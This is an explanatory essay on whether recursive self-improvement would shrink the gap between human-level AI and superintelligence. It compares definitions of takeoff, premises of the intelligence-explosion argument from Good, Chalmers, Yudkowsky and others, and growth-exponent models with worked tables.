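# Whether recursive self-improvement would shorten the gap from human-level AI to superintelligence to years or months

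## What the gap between AGI and superintelligence is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, is an AI system that can do nearly all cognitive work about as well as a skilled human. Superintelligence is an AI system that is far better at that work than the best humans. The gap is the calendar time between the first AGI and the first superintelligence. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how fast superintelligence would follow human-level AI. Once AI systems do the research that improves AI, each advance could speed up the next, which might shrink the gap to years or even months.

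A gap of thirty years would leave room for trial and error. Developers could test one generation of systems and fix its faults before building a much stronger one, and legislators could see what went wrong before writing rules. Six months would leave time for very little of this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the world would have to deal with a series of hard problems much faster than human institutions can handle. It grants that a superintelligence that shared human aims might solve some of them, but argues that other remedies, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people start on them beforehand. People's policy recommendations also depend on how long they expect the gap to be. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the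 research organisation RAND, describes wargames from 2024 in which players' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had.

*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes that the literature often treats AGI, superintelligence and "ultraintelligence" as interchangeable. Ultraintelligence is I. J. Good's 1965 word for a machine that outdoes people in every intellectual activity. The terms need careful definitions, because if they all meant the same thing, there would be no gap to measure.

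Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems, which then contribute more. The term covers both a model that writes half of a laboratory's code and one that runs a whole research programme. Sarma and colleagues set a higher threshold, the automation of all or nearly all AI research and development, though they point out that existing systems already write code, help design experiments and supply training data for their successors. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI does the research. It does not imply infinite growth, and could slow down after two years. Takeoff is the transition from about human-level AI to AI far beyond that level, and takeoff speed is how long the transition takes.

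Compute is the processing that AI uses. Training compute builds a model. Experimental compute tests research ideas, usually in training runs much smaller than the main one. Inference compute runs the finished model, and so limits how many copies can work at once. All three draw on the same stock of chips. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a companion to the scenario *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) picture a typical month at a leading developer in which most of the compute goes into one big new training run and the research teams share the rest for small experiments.

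Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute it takes to reach a given capability. If a new method reaches the same capability with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled, and the developer's existing chips can do what previously required twice as many. In a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson multiplies training compute by algorithmic efficiency to get what he calls effective compute. In his illustration, one arithmetic operation in training with 2025 methods may achieve as much as ten with 2020 methods. Much of the argument about a short gap depends on efficiency rather than chips because, as Kokotajlo and Lifland explain, a developer can use a better algorithm almost immediately, while a better chip design takes substantial time to manufacture at scale.

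### Where the clock starts and stops

The best-known measure of takeoff comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which measures the time from human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, he sorts takeoffs into three classes: slow ones last decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes to days. His endpoint is far above human level. On his illustrative curve, a machine passes human level and then "crossover", the point beyond which its further improvement comes mainly from its own work. It then matches the whole of human civilisation by itself before reaching what he calls strong superintelligence.

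Other definitions of superintelligence set different thresholds. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. This is a much higher threshold than outperforming the best individual, since a thousand good researchers working together can do things that none of them could do alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland require a system to surpass the best human professional at every cognitive task, by twice the margin that separates the best professional from the median one. A machine could plausibly meet one of these standards years before it met another.

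Definitions of the starting point vary even more. Kokotajlo and Lifland start from the "superhuman coder", an AI system that does the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. Their full definition requires that an AI company be able to use 5 percent of its compute to run thirty times as many agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks thirty times faster than the company's best coder. Such a system need not be an AGI, because human scientists may still choose which experiments are worth writing and running. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to automate coding first because training data for it is plentiful and because checking whether a program works is easier than judging whether a research idea was good.

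From there, their milestones are an AI system that matches the best human researcher, then one vastly better than any human researcher, and finally superintelligence. Their median estimate for the whole progression was about a year. None of these milestones is AGI in the sense used here. Two concern only skill at AI research, and an AI system could be a superb researcher but a mediocre lawyer.

Davidson measures a different gap, from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes to their software and working practices, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. Automating a task, as opposed to merely performing it, also requires enough compute to run as many copies of the AI as it takes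 to replace the people who do the task now. He admits that 20 percent is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as automated driving could be enough to reach 5 percent, and by 50 percent AI might already have transformed the economy. He roughly estimates that AI at the 20 percent mark could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, since human labour earns about half of a world product of $100 trillion, and a fifth of that half is $10 trillion.

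So Davidson and Bostrom both use the term "takeoff", but Davidson's interval ends roughly where Bostrom's begins. Davidson chose his interval deliberately, because he thinks the more important disagreement is about the period between AI that is hugely useful but below human level and AI that is fully human-level. He treats the time from AGI to superintelligence, which he guesses is less than a year, as a side question.

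Even with both percentages fixed, the length of the gap depends on which tasks are counted. Davidson's simulations give a median of 2.9 years for tasks across the whole economy and 4.3 years for tasks in software and hardware research. He allows that AI research may be easier to automate than other work. If so, AI reaches the 20 percent mark in research sooner, before it has sped up that research much, so progress is slow at first.

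Writers also define "fast" and "slow" differently, so two people who both predict a slow takeoff may expect very different things. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, call a takeoff fast if it takes months, weeks or days, and slow if it takes years or decades. A takeoff of eight months is therefore fast by their definition and moderate by Bostrom's. Sarma and colleagues explain that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if economic output doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one. That is gradual only compared with a sudden jump, since a four-year doubling would be extremely rapid growth by historical standards.

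### One invented timeline

Suppose AI systems take over all coding in January 2028. In January 2030 they become able to do all cognitive work as well as skilled humans, and in July 2030 the first superintelligence appears.

Takeoff took 30 months if measured from automated coding, roughly the starting point in *AI 2027*, and 6 months if measured from human-level AI, Bostrom's starting point. Davidson's measure ends in January 2030, so it excludes the final six months. In Cotton-Barratt and Ord's terms, 30 months is a slow takeoff and 6 months is a fast one, although both figures describe the same history.

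Which figure to use depends on its purpose. The definition of the gap adopted at the start gives 6 months, which is correct but could be rather misleading for a government deciding when to react. If automated coding had been speeding up AI research since 2028, much of the acceleration would have happened before AGI, and a government that waited for AGI before reacting would have let 24 of its 30 months go by.

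The invented history is also too simple because it gives a date for reaching human level, while real systems have very uneven abilities. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 attempt by Dan Hendrycks and others to score AI systems on ten domains of human cognition, with a well-educated adult as the standard. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, but the totals don't show their severe weaknesses in basic abilities such as long-term memory. A system this uneven does not reach human level on any particular day, since it may surpass people at coding years before it surpasses them in long-term memory.

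In the timeline, AI systems might do everything to a professional standard by January 2029 except work that relies on long-term memory, and overcome that last weakness in January 2030. If superintelligence then arrives in July 2030, two forecasters who agree on all these facts could still report different gaps. A strict forecaster, who requires every ability, dates AGI to January 2030 and reports a gap of 6 months. One who requires only "nearly all" cognitive work may date it to January 2029 and report a gap of 18 months.

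A stricter definition of AGI tends to shorten the gap to superintelligence. It takes longer to meet, and by then the system will have further surpassed humans at everything else. Some forecasters use a strict definition. Sarma and colleagues list one on which AGI must match or exceed the best human professionals, rather than typical ones, at virtually all cognitive tasks. But superintelligence also has to be far better than people at nearly everything, so a stubborn weakness can delay it as well as AGI. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AGI may not arrive as a single step change, in which case any date for it will be partly a convention. A claim about the length of the gap therefore means little unless it defines both AGI and superintelligence.

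### Capability, impact and choice

All the clocks above measure capability takeoff, the growth in what AI systems can do, or could do if organisations chose to use them. Impact takeoff, the growth in their effect on the economy and society, is separate. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Organisations then build it into products and everyday work, and later its effects become measurable in productivity, employment or the balance of power between states. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

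The delay between stages can be long. Productivity gains in American manufacturing lagged the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades. Software spreads faster than wiring, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, but signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a hospital around one. AI researchers seem to expect a long delay between capability and use. In a 2023 survey, also cited by Sarma and colleagues, their median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labour, which requires employers to deploy the machines as well, was 2116.

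Cotton-Barratt and Ord allow takeoff to end either when AI far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas or when AI does almost all economically productive work. The choice matters to outside observers because capabilities could rise very quickly within a few laboratories while the economy changed little, in which case economic statistics would give almost no warning.

The length of the gap also depends on human decisions. A forecast may describe how fast progress could go if developers pushed ahead as hard as they could, or how fast it will go given that some may choose to wait, and forecasters do not always make clear which they mean. The scenario dates that Kokotajlo and Lifland list beside their own projections come from what they label the "racing ending". In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks what pace would be best for people alive today. Under many of the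 assumptions he tries, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment, though developers may not follow this advice.

A pause, or a gate (a rule that stops the next round of self-improvement until a stated condition is met), could lengthen the gap without slowing the research itself. A two-year gap between AGI and superintelligence could mean that the research was hard, or that the developer spent eighteen of those months waiting.

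## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

The argument for a short gap dates back to the statistician I. J. Good (1965). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, he wrote, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

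Good needed only a few lines for this. In full, the argument has five premises:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual task.
2. A machine that is better than humans at intellectual tasks can design better machines than humans can.
3. Those machines can do the same in turn, and so can their successors.
4. The gains do not shrink too fast from one round to the next.
5. Nothing outside the loop holds it back.

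Good states the first two premises explicitly. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the third is only implicit in Good's argument, although Good's abstract predicts that ultraintelligent machines will design all later ones. Good does not argue for the last two premises, and without them an explosion need not follow.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives a case in which the gains shrink too fast for an explosion. One machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, the next is 5 percent more intelligent than the first, the next 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine is better than its designer, so the first three premises always hold, but the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent. If every generation gained 10 percent instead, intelligence would grow a hundredfold in 49 generations.

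Even that would not show that the gap lasts months. Forty-nine rounds would take almost two years at two weeks each, or 49 years at a year each. Predicting a short gap requires estimates of how long a round takes and how far superintelligence is from AGI.

Chalmers, who defends the argument, makes only a modest claim about time. He divides the path from human-level AI into two steps. The first leads to AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and the second to superintelligence, which he suggests is at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. He says each step will come "soon after" the one before, which he defines as within decades. He thinks "within years" would also be reasonable, but this shorter estimate depends on an extra assumption, that the later machines will run on hardware much faster than the brain.

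A separate argument, which Chalmers calls the speed explosion and traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985, gives much shorter times. Suppose computers double in speed with every two years of research. Once AI systems do the research, the first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. All the doublings take no more than four years in total, however many there are. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a version of this argument in 1996 and predicted a singularity by 2021, an estimate he later dropped. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion holds only if thinking is the only part of research that takes time. Chip factories also have to be built, and construction does not double in speed when the designers think twice as fast.

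### From a cleverer machine to a better designer

Hardly anyone disputes that designing machines is an intellectual task. It is less obvious that a machine cleverer than any human would be better at designing AI, because modern AI systems are designed by large teams using chips, software and published results from many thousands of other people. A machine could outdo each of these people and still not outdo all of them together. A developer could compensate by running many copies of the machine, but then the premise depends on how many copies it can run as well as on how clever each one is.

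"Intelligence" may not be one thing that a machine can have more of, but Chalmers shows that the argument can be made without the word. It requires only some ability, such as programming, where systems with more of it can build systems with proportionately more still. That ability will then explode if nothing intervenes. Other abilities will explode too only if they are correlated with it, and Chalmers regards the strength of those correlations as an open question.

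An explosion in programming ability alone would therefore not produce superintelligence. Chalmers answers that a superb designer could build other systems that have the missing abilities. That seems plausible for abilities that a computer can easily practise and test, but less plausible for those that depend on years of experience with patients or clients.

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made a more basic objection in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Most of what people can do comes from language, tools and the accumulated knowledge of others, so a better brain in the same surroundings would soon reach the limits those surroundings set.

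Chollet's objection works well against a machine that thinks its way to superintelligence in isolation. It works less well against an AI system inside a research laboratory, where the system has the same code, past results and chips as human researchers. The system would also improve its surroundings, since any tool it wrote would be available in the next round. I think Chollet's objection still supports a narrower but important point, that the surroundings have to improve along with the system and that some of them, such as data about the physical world, may improve slowly.

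The argument also needs an AI-building method that still works beyond human level, which Chalmers calls an extendible method. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but offers parents no obvious way to make each generation cleverer than the last. Simulating a human brain has a similar limit, since a more accurate simulation is only more like the original. Machine learning looks better suited, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Chalmers adds that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper limit of intelligence.

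### Whether the gains hold up

Chalmers's version of the fourth premise, which he calls the proportionality thesis, is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, if the first machine to surpass its human designers is 10 percent more intelligent than they are, it can design one at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and each successor can do the same. The thesis has to hold for only one kind of AI, and only for as many rounds as it takes to reach superintelligence.

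He admits that the result depends on how one measures intelligence. On a logarithmic scale, the same series of machines would advance by equal steps, and each step would be a smaller proportion of the total than the one before. He therefore restricts the argument to scales that fit the ordinary idea of being far more intelligent than a human.

Chalmers gives little evidence for the proportionality thesis. He expects a 10 percent gain in the relevant abilities to lead to breakthroughs, and so to later gains of more than 10 percent. He also observes that a fairly small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, can determine whether someone invents the computer or nothing important. But Turing also had training and colleagues that the average person lacked, and a comparison of two people cannot show whether the tenth generation of machines would gain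 as much as the second. A journal later published 26 responses to the article, and Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of them focused on the thesis.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats self-improvement as a form of investment, in which an AI system spends cognitive work on better algorithms or faster computers, which then let it do more cognitive work. The paper compares the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" to the multiplication factor k in a nuclear reactor, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

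If k is below 1, self-improvement fizzles. This would happen if each equal step in performance required many times more work than the last, so that returns grew only as the logarithm of the work. If the logarithm were base ten, a system that put a million units of work into improving itself would gain six units, and adding those six to the million would increase the gain by less than a hundred-thousandth of a unit. If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up growth gradually, much as the world economy has compounded for decades. Yudkowsky reserves the term "intelligence explosion" for a k far above 1.

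Yudkowsky favours this last case, partly because of human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so gains in intelligence do not seem to have become steeply harder to evolve. He calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified". Even a careful version would cover only brains up to the human level, and further gains might become steeply harder above it. He presents the size of the returns as an open problem.

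The reactor comparison also shows why the size of the returns does not determine the speed. In the first man-made reactor, in Chicago in 1942, the return, k, was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged late, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same k, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times faster.

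Bostrom's version of the argument, in *Superintelligence*, is an equation, which *Superintelligence 6* gives as follows: the rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. Suppose a system does all the work of improving itself, and its optimization power doubles when its intelligence doubles. After that doubling, the system improves twice as fast if recalcitrance has stayed the same. If recalcitrance has also doubled, the system improves no faster than before, and there is no explosion.

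The equation is true almost by definition, so the argument depends on reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Bostrom suggests that a new human-level system could make quick gains by reading the internet or by acquiring more hardware. Some readers who discussed the chapter in *Superintelligence 6* replied that developers would probably use up such gains on the way to human level, and that each is available only once. They were right at least about reading, since developers trained language models on much of the internet's text long before anyone could plausibly call those models human-level.

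*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) argues that the hypothesis rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that Chalmers and Bostrom fail to overcome the case for scepticism. This criticism of their arguments seems fair. Chalmers relies mainly on intuition and examples, and Bostrom's equation needs a value for recalcitrance that nobody had measured. But a lack of support for the growth assumptions does not show that they are false. Testing them requires evidence about how hard AI research is becoming.

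Thorstad also argues against a strong claim, that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. In the published version of *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the claim also includes that this growth must lead to a discontinuity in human history. A more modest speed-up could still matter a lot. If AI made research five times faster for two years and the effect then faded, developers would have made ten years of progress in two. Ord notes that recent models of an intelligence explosion often track the efficiency of AI systems instead of their intelligence, which avoids the problem of measuring intelligence but leaves open how much efficiency it takes to get a superintelligence.

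### What could hold the loop back

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky, in online posts that later became a book, about whether an AI system could improve its own abilities very quickly, or "foom". Hanson thought that progress comes mostly from many small innovations that people across the economy make and share, and only rarely from one deep insight. If so, a single self-improving machine would have to out-invent the rest of the world to pull ahead of it. Most of what the machine needed for its next round of self-improvement would come from outside, so its progress would depend on how fast the rest of the world innovated.

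Yudkowsky replies that farming, science and computers all made people more productive, but nobody could use those gains to enlarge their brain or speed up their neurons. An AI system could do the equivalent. This is a good reason to doubt that past growth rates will continue once AI does the research, but we cannot infer the new rate from it.

Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about whether growth would accelerate across the whole economy or inside one project that leaves everyone else behind. They disagreed less about whether it would be fast. Yudkowsky cites work from 1998 in which Hanson predicts that machine intelligence would make the world economy double every month to every year, whereas doubling now takes decades. An economy-wide acceleration would probably still take years to produce superintelligence, because it would depend on factories and markets. Yudkowsky's 2008 estimate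 was "weeks or less" once self-improvement became self-sustaining.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, quotes that estimate and argues against it because experiments take time however intelligent the experimenter is. He simulated agents that search for improvements by testing one idea after another. More intelligent agents choose better ideas, but each test takes just as long. An agent that deliberately picks the best idea 90 percent of the time can be at most nine times faster than one that does so 10 percent of the time. When Luuk made each test take 100 times longer, to represent physical experiments, even an agent that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4.

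Much of the simulation's result follows from its assumption that intelligence has no effect on how long a test takes. A better scientist can often think of a quicker test, or learn more from the same one. Luuk also accepts that the constraint is weaker in purely digital work, and much of AI research consists of running code. His argument is therefore stronger against the claim that a superintelligence could invent new physical technology within days than against the claim that one could emerge from a year of software research. However, large training runs can take months even though they are digital.

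Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle to the self-improvement loop is that humans or AI systems will choose not to build the next system, or will stop others from building it. He considers this more likely than wars, energy shortages or other disasters. When he discussed it with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent such research, because a foreign power might then develop the technology first.

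Yudkowsky recommends first asking how fast self-improvement could go if a system pursued it as hard as possible, without deliberate restraint. If even that rate is slow, nobody needs to design a system that holds back. His advice also guards against a circular argument in which someone says controls are unnecessary because an explosion is impossible, then answers every doubt by saying controls would prevent one.

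### Whether the loop starts before AGI

Good's argument begins with a machine that already surpasses everyone at every intellectual task. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) expects a continuous acceleration rather than a sudden breakthrough within a small group. He argues that before anyone builds an AI system that is superb at research, someone will build one that is slightly worse, and before that one that is merely useful. Each would speed up research to some extent. He therefore expects weaker systems to have transformed the world by the time AGI arrives.

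Christiano could accept all five premises, because he disagrees only about when the loop begins. Chalmers also allows that a system far below human level could start the process if it could improve itself. The main alternative, which Bostrom raises, is that AI research lacks one crucial insight, and systems will be of little use as researchers until somebody finds it. A reader in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion replied that such cases seem rare on a large scale, and that one could raise the same possibility about any technology.

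Continuous growth can be fast. A comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano, describes an economy in which AI output adds to human output and triples every year. If human output is 100, total output rises from about 101 to 200 in the four years before AI output catches up, and a little ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling. The next year, AI output grows from 100 to 300 and the total doubles again, to 400. This barely qualifies as a slow takeoff under Christiano's definition, because a four-year doubling comes before the first one-year doubling. If AI output grew any faster, the takeoff would count as fast, although the curve would be just as smooth. The commenter had raised his probability of a fast takeoff in this sense from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent.

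Weaker AI systems might shorten the gap between AGI and superintelligence by speeding up research before AGI arrives. If they have already made research several times faster by then, the remaining work begins at that higher speed.

### What the disagreement depends on

Most of these disputes are about the size of four quantities:

- Returns: how much a given improvement in AI systems adds to their ability to make the next one. Chalmers, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Thorstad mainly disagree about this.
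- Inputs: how much the loop needs from outside, such as chips, data, experiments and other people's inventions. Hanson and Chollet both think it needs a lot.
- Time per round: how long it takes to get from one improved system to the next. Luuk's fixed testing times and the late neutrons in the Chicago reactor both concern this quantity.
- Distance: how much better than AGI a system has to be to count as a superintelligence.

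Someone who correctly estimates only the gain per round or only the length of a round can still be badly wrong about the gap. If each round brings a 10 percent gain and takes a month, a tenfold improvement takes 25 months and a hundredfold improvement takes 49. If each round took a week, the hundredfold improvement would take less than a year.

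## When self-improvement makes an exponential curve steepen

In the speed explosion, which goes back to Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the last. The first takes two years, so all of them together take four. The doubling times halve only if machines do all the research, thinking is the only part of the research that takes time, and each doubling needs the same amount of thinking as the one before.

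The last condition is doubtful, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use a toy model to work out what happens without it. The model starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double algorithmic efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers, the first three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and in the model an infinite series of doublings fits into eight months. If each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers, the growth in the workforce offsets the extra work, and every doubling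 takes two months.

Solomonoff's own equations give a less dramatic result than the halving series because they include the expense of buying machines. Computing power per dollar doubles every four years while human researchers work alone, and every two years once the machines have doubled the size of the research community. How soon the equations reach infinity depends on the yearly budget. If a year's budget could buy machines equal to the whole human research community at the starting price, it takes about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes about 21 and a half, which is less than five times as long as with the full budget. Solomonoff regarded the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, but he thought the research community could well grow a hundredfold in the 11 years of the tenth-budget case.

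### The growth equation

A single equation covers most of these cases, at least roughly:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it is increasing, k is a constant that sets the pace, and p is the growth exponent. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^(p−1), which is the proportion by which A grows per year. Whether the growth rate rises or falls as A increases depends only on p:

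- If p is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. At p = 0, A gains the same amount every year, and at p = 1/2 it grows roughly as the square of the time.
- If p is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential.
- If p is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises. Each doubling takes less time than the last, and the curve has a vertical asymptote, a date before which A exceeds every finite level.

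In the halving series, p is 2, because doubling A also doubles the growth rate. In the toy model, p is about 0.4 when each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, and about 1.4 when it takes 1.5 times as many.

### Where the exponent comes from

The usual way to derive p starts from a model of national economies. Earlier models implied that an economy with more researchers would grow permanently faster, and Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicted this. His alternative, in the notation that Ord uses, is:

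dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each of them is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating work or getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only ten times faster. The exponent β, which is above 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the team stays the same, A's growth rate halves by the time A has quadrupled.

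With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth slows. Steady growth requires a growing number of researchers. If their number increases by 1 percent a year, A eventually grows by about λ/β percent a year. Jones therefore concluded that the long-run growth rate depends on population growth.

AI researchers differ from human ones because better algorithms directly increase their number. Suppose AI does all the research using a fixed amount of compute, C. When efficiency doubles, the developer can run twice as much AI labour on the same chips, so L = CA. Substituting CA for L gives:

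dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The growth exponent is therefore p = 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while the harder ideas divide it by 2^β. Growth steepens if λ exceeds β. Ord calls the result a labour explosion, since the model only adds more AI labour of the same quality. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

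The return to research gives another way to state the condition. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When research effort grows steadily, the return is λ/β, so it exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, which is also when p exceeds 1. This version is useful because people can estimate the return before AI automates anything, by comparing how fast efficiency and research effort have grown.

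The return shows whether growth steepens, but not how sharply. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.4, the return is 2 and p is 1.4, so each doubling takes 24 percent less time than the last. If λ is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the return is still 2, but p is 1.1, so each doubling takes only 7 percent less time.

Ord uses r for the growth exponent, while Eth and Davidson use it for the return to research. The threshold is 1 in both cases, so a reader who confuses them will still be right about whether growth steepens but may be badly wrong about the speed. Suppose r is 3 and the first doubling takes 30 days. If r is the return to research and λ is 1, the next two doublings take 19 and 12 days, and the curve reaches its asymptote after about 81 days. If r is the growth exponent, they take 7.5 and about 2 days, and the curve reaches its asymptote after 40 days. Jones's model rules out a growth exponent of 3, because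 λ is at most 1 and β is above 0, which keeps the exponent p below 2.

### How far to trust the derivation

The step L = CA assumes that every gain in efficiency turns fully into research labour. Algorithmic efficiency concerns the compute needed for training, while the number of AI researchers depends on the compute needed to run a finished model. Eth and Davidson estimate that both kinds of efficiency have been doubling about every six months, so treating them as one describes the past reasonably well, though they could still diverge.

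*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) avoids the assumption by separating the loop into links. One link runs from algorithmic efficiency to AI capability, and another from capability to new algorithmic improvements. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1 percent. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the loop, and adding the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones gives the equivalent of p. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, p is 1.1 when a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds 1 percent to effective research labour. If the same gain adds only half a percent, p is 0.8 and the explosion dies out.

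Cunningham and colleagues also allow the elasticities to change over time. They define self-sustaining acceleration as a growth rate that rises with the level of technology while outside inputs such as human labour stay fixed, and they point out that such acceleration can last for a while and then stop. If p starts at 1.2 and falls to 0.8 as some input becomes scarce, there is a spurt of growth that never gets near an asymptote. The spurt could still produce superintelligence, depending on when it ends.

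In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Phil Trammell (2026), an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, instead finds it implausible that λ is constant. A constant λ means that doubling the workforce always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether from a thousand to two thousand or from a billion to two billion. However many of today's engineers joined a robot factory, they could not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test improvements in sequence. He argues that at any given time, only a limited number of researchers can usefully work at once. Better tools for dividing and coordinating work raise the limit, but people or AI systems have to invent those tools too.

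In Trammell's account, automated research then has three possible outcomes. If the limit rises as fast as the workforce grows, the standard result is unchanged. If it rises somewhat more slowly, the explosion is slower. If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may increase the growth rate without making it keep rising. Trammell still expects some kind of technological explosion, but he acknowledges that hardly anyone has studied how fast the limit rises. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem to see when extra agents stop helping.

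In an afterthought to his article, Solomonoff suggested that a machine with n times the processing capacity would do much more than n times as much science, because its parts could share everything they knew, while human scientists have to explain themselves in words. That would make λ larger than 1. AI agents share files and results more easily than people, but Trammell notes that copies of one model have highly correlated biases, so a thousand of them may all overlook the same idea. Estimates of λ from human research may therefore be too low or too high for AI, and the difference could determine whether growth steepens.

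### A thousandfold gain

Some arithmetic shows how much the exponent p matters. Suppose, for illustration, that algorithmic efficiency is initially growing at a rate that would triple it in a year if the rate stayed constant, and that superintelligence requires a thousandfold gain. If the starting growth rate is g, an M-fold gain takes (1 − M^(1−p)) / ((p − 1)g), or ln M / g when p is 1. Tripling in a year means g is ln 3, or about 1.1.

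| Growth exponent p | First tenfold gain | Second tenfold gain | Third tenfold gain | Thousandfold gain | Thousandfold gain if research starts ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 32 months | 51 months | 80 months | 13.6 years | 16 months |
| 1 | 25 months | 25 months | 25 months | 6.3 years | 7.5 months |
| 1.2 | 20 months | 13 months | 8 months | 3.4 years | 4 months |

By the end, the growth rate has quadrupled at p = 1.2 and fallen to a quarter of its original value at p = 0.8. The total times differ by a factor of four, but none of the three exponents produces a gap of months by itself.

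The last column assumes that automation makes research ten times faster at the start, which multiplies k by ten and cuts each time to a tenth. Even the curve that slows down then reaches a thousandfold gain in 16 months. So a large enough initial speed-up can produce a gap of months even if growth never steepens. Ord makes the same point by supposing that human-only progress follows some curve A(t). If AI changes it to A(10t), the curve keeps its shape, but each year brings a decade's worth of progress.

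Steepening alone is much less effective at shortening the gap. Without any initial speed-up, p would have to be about 1.9 to fit the thousandfold gain into one year. Under Jones's model, that requires a return to research of at least 11, whereas Eth and Davidson's best guess is between 0.5 and 2 if compute stays fixed.

A fizzle can also be fast at first. Eth and Davidson give an example with a return of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency still grows about thirtyfold in ten months. They think this is perhaps similar to the yearly improvement in leading AI systems when they wrote, which came partly from more and better chips. But the thirtyfold growth would happen when AI systems could already do all of AI research.

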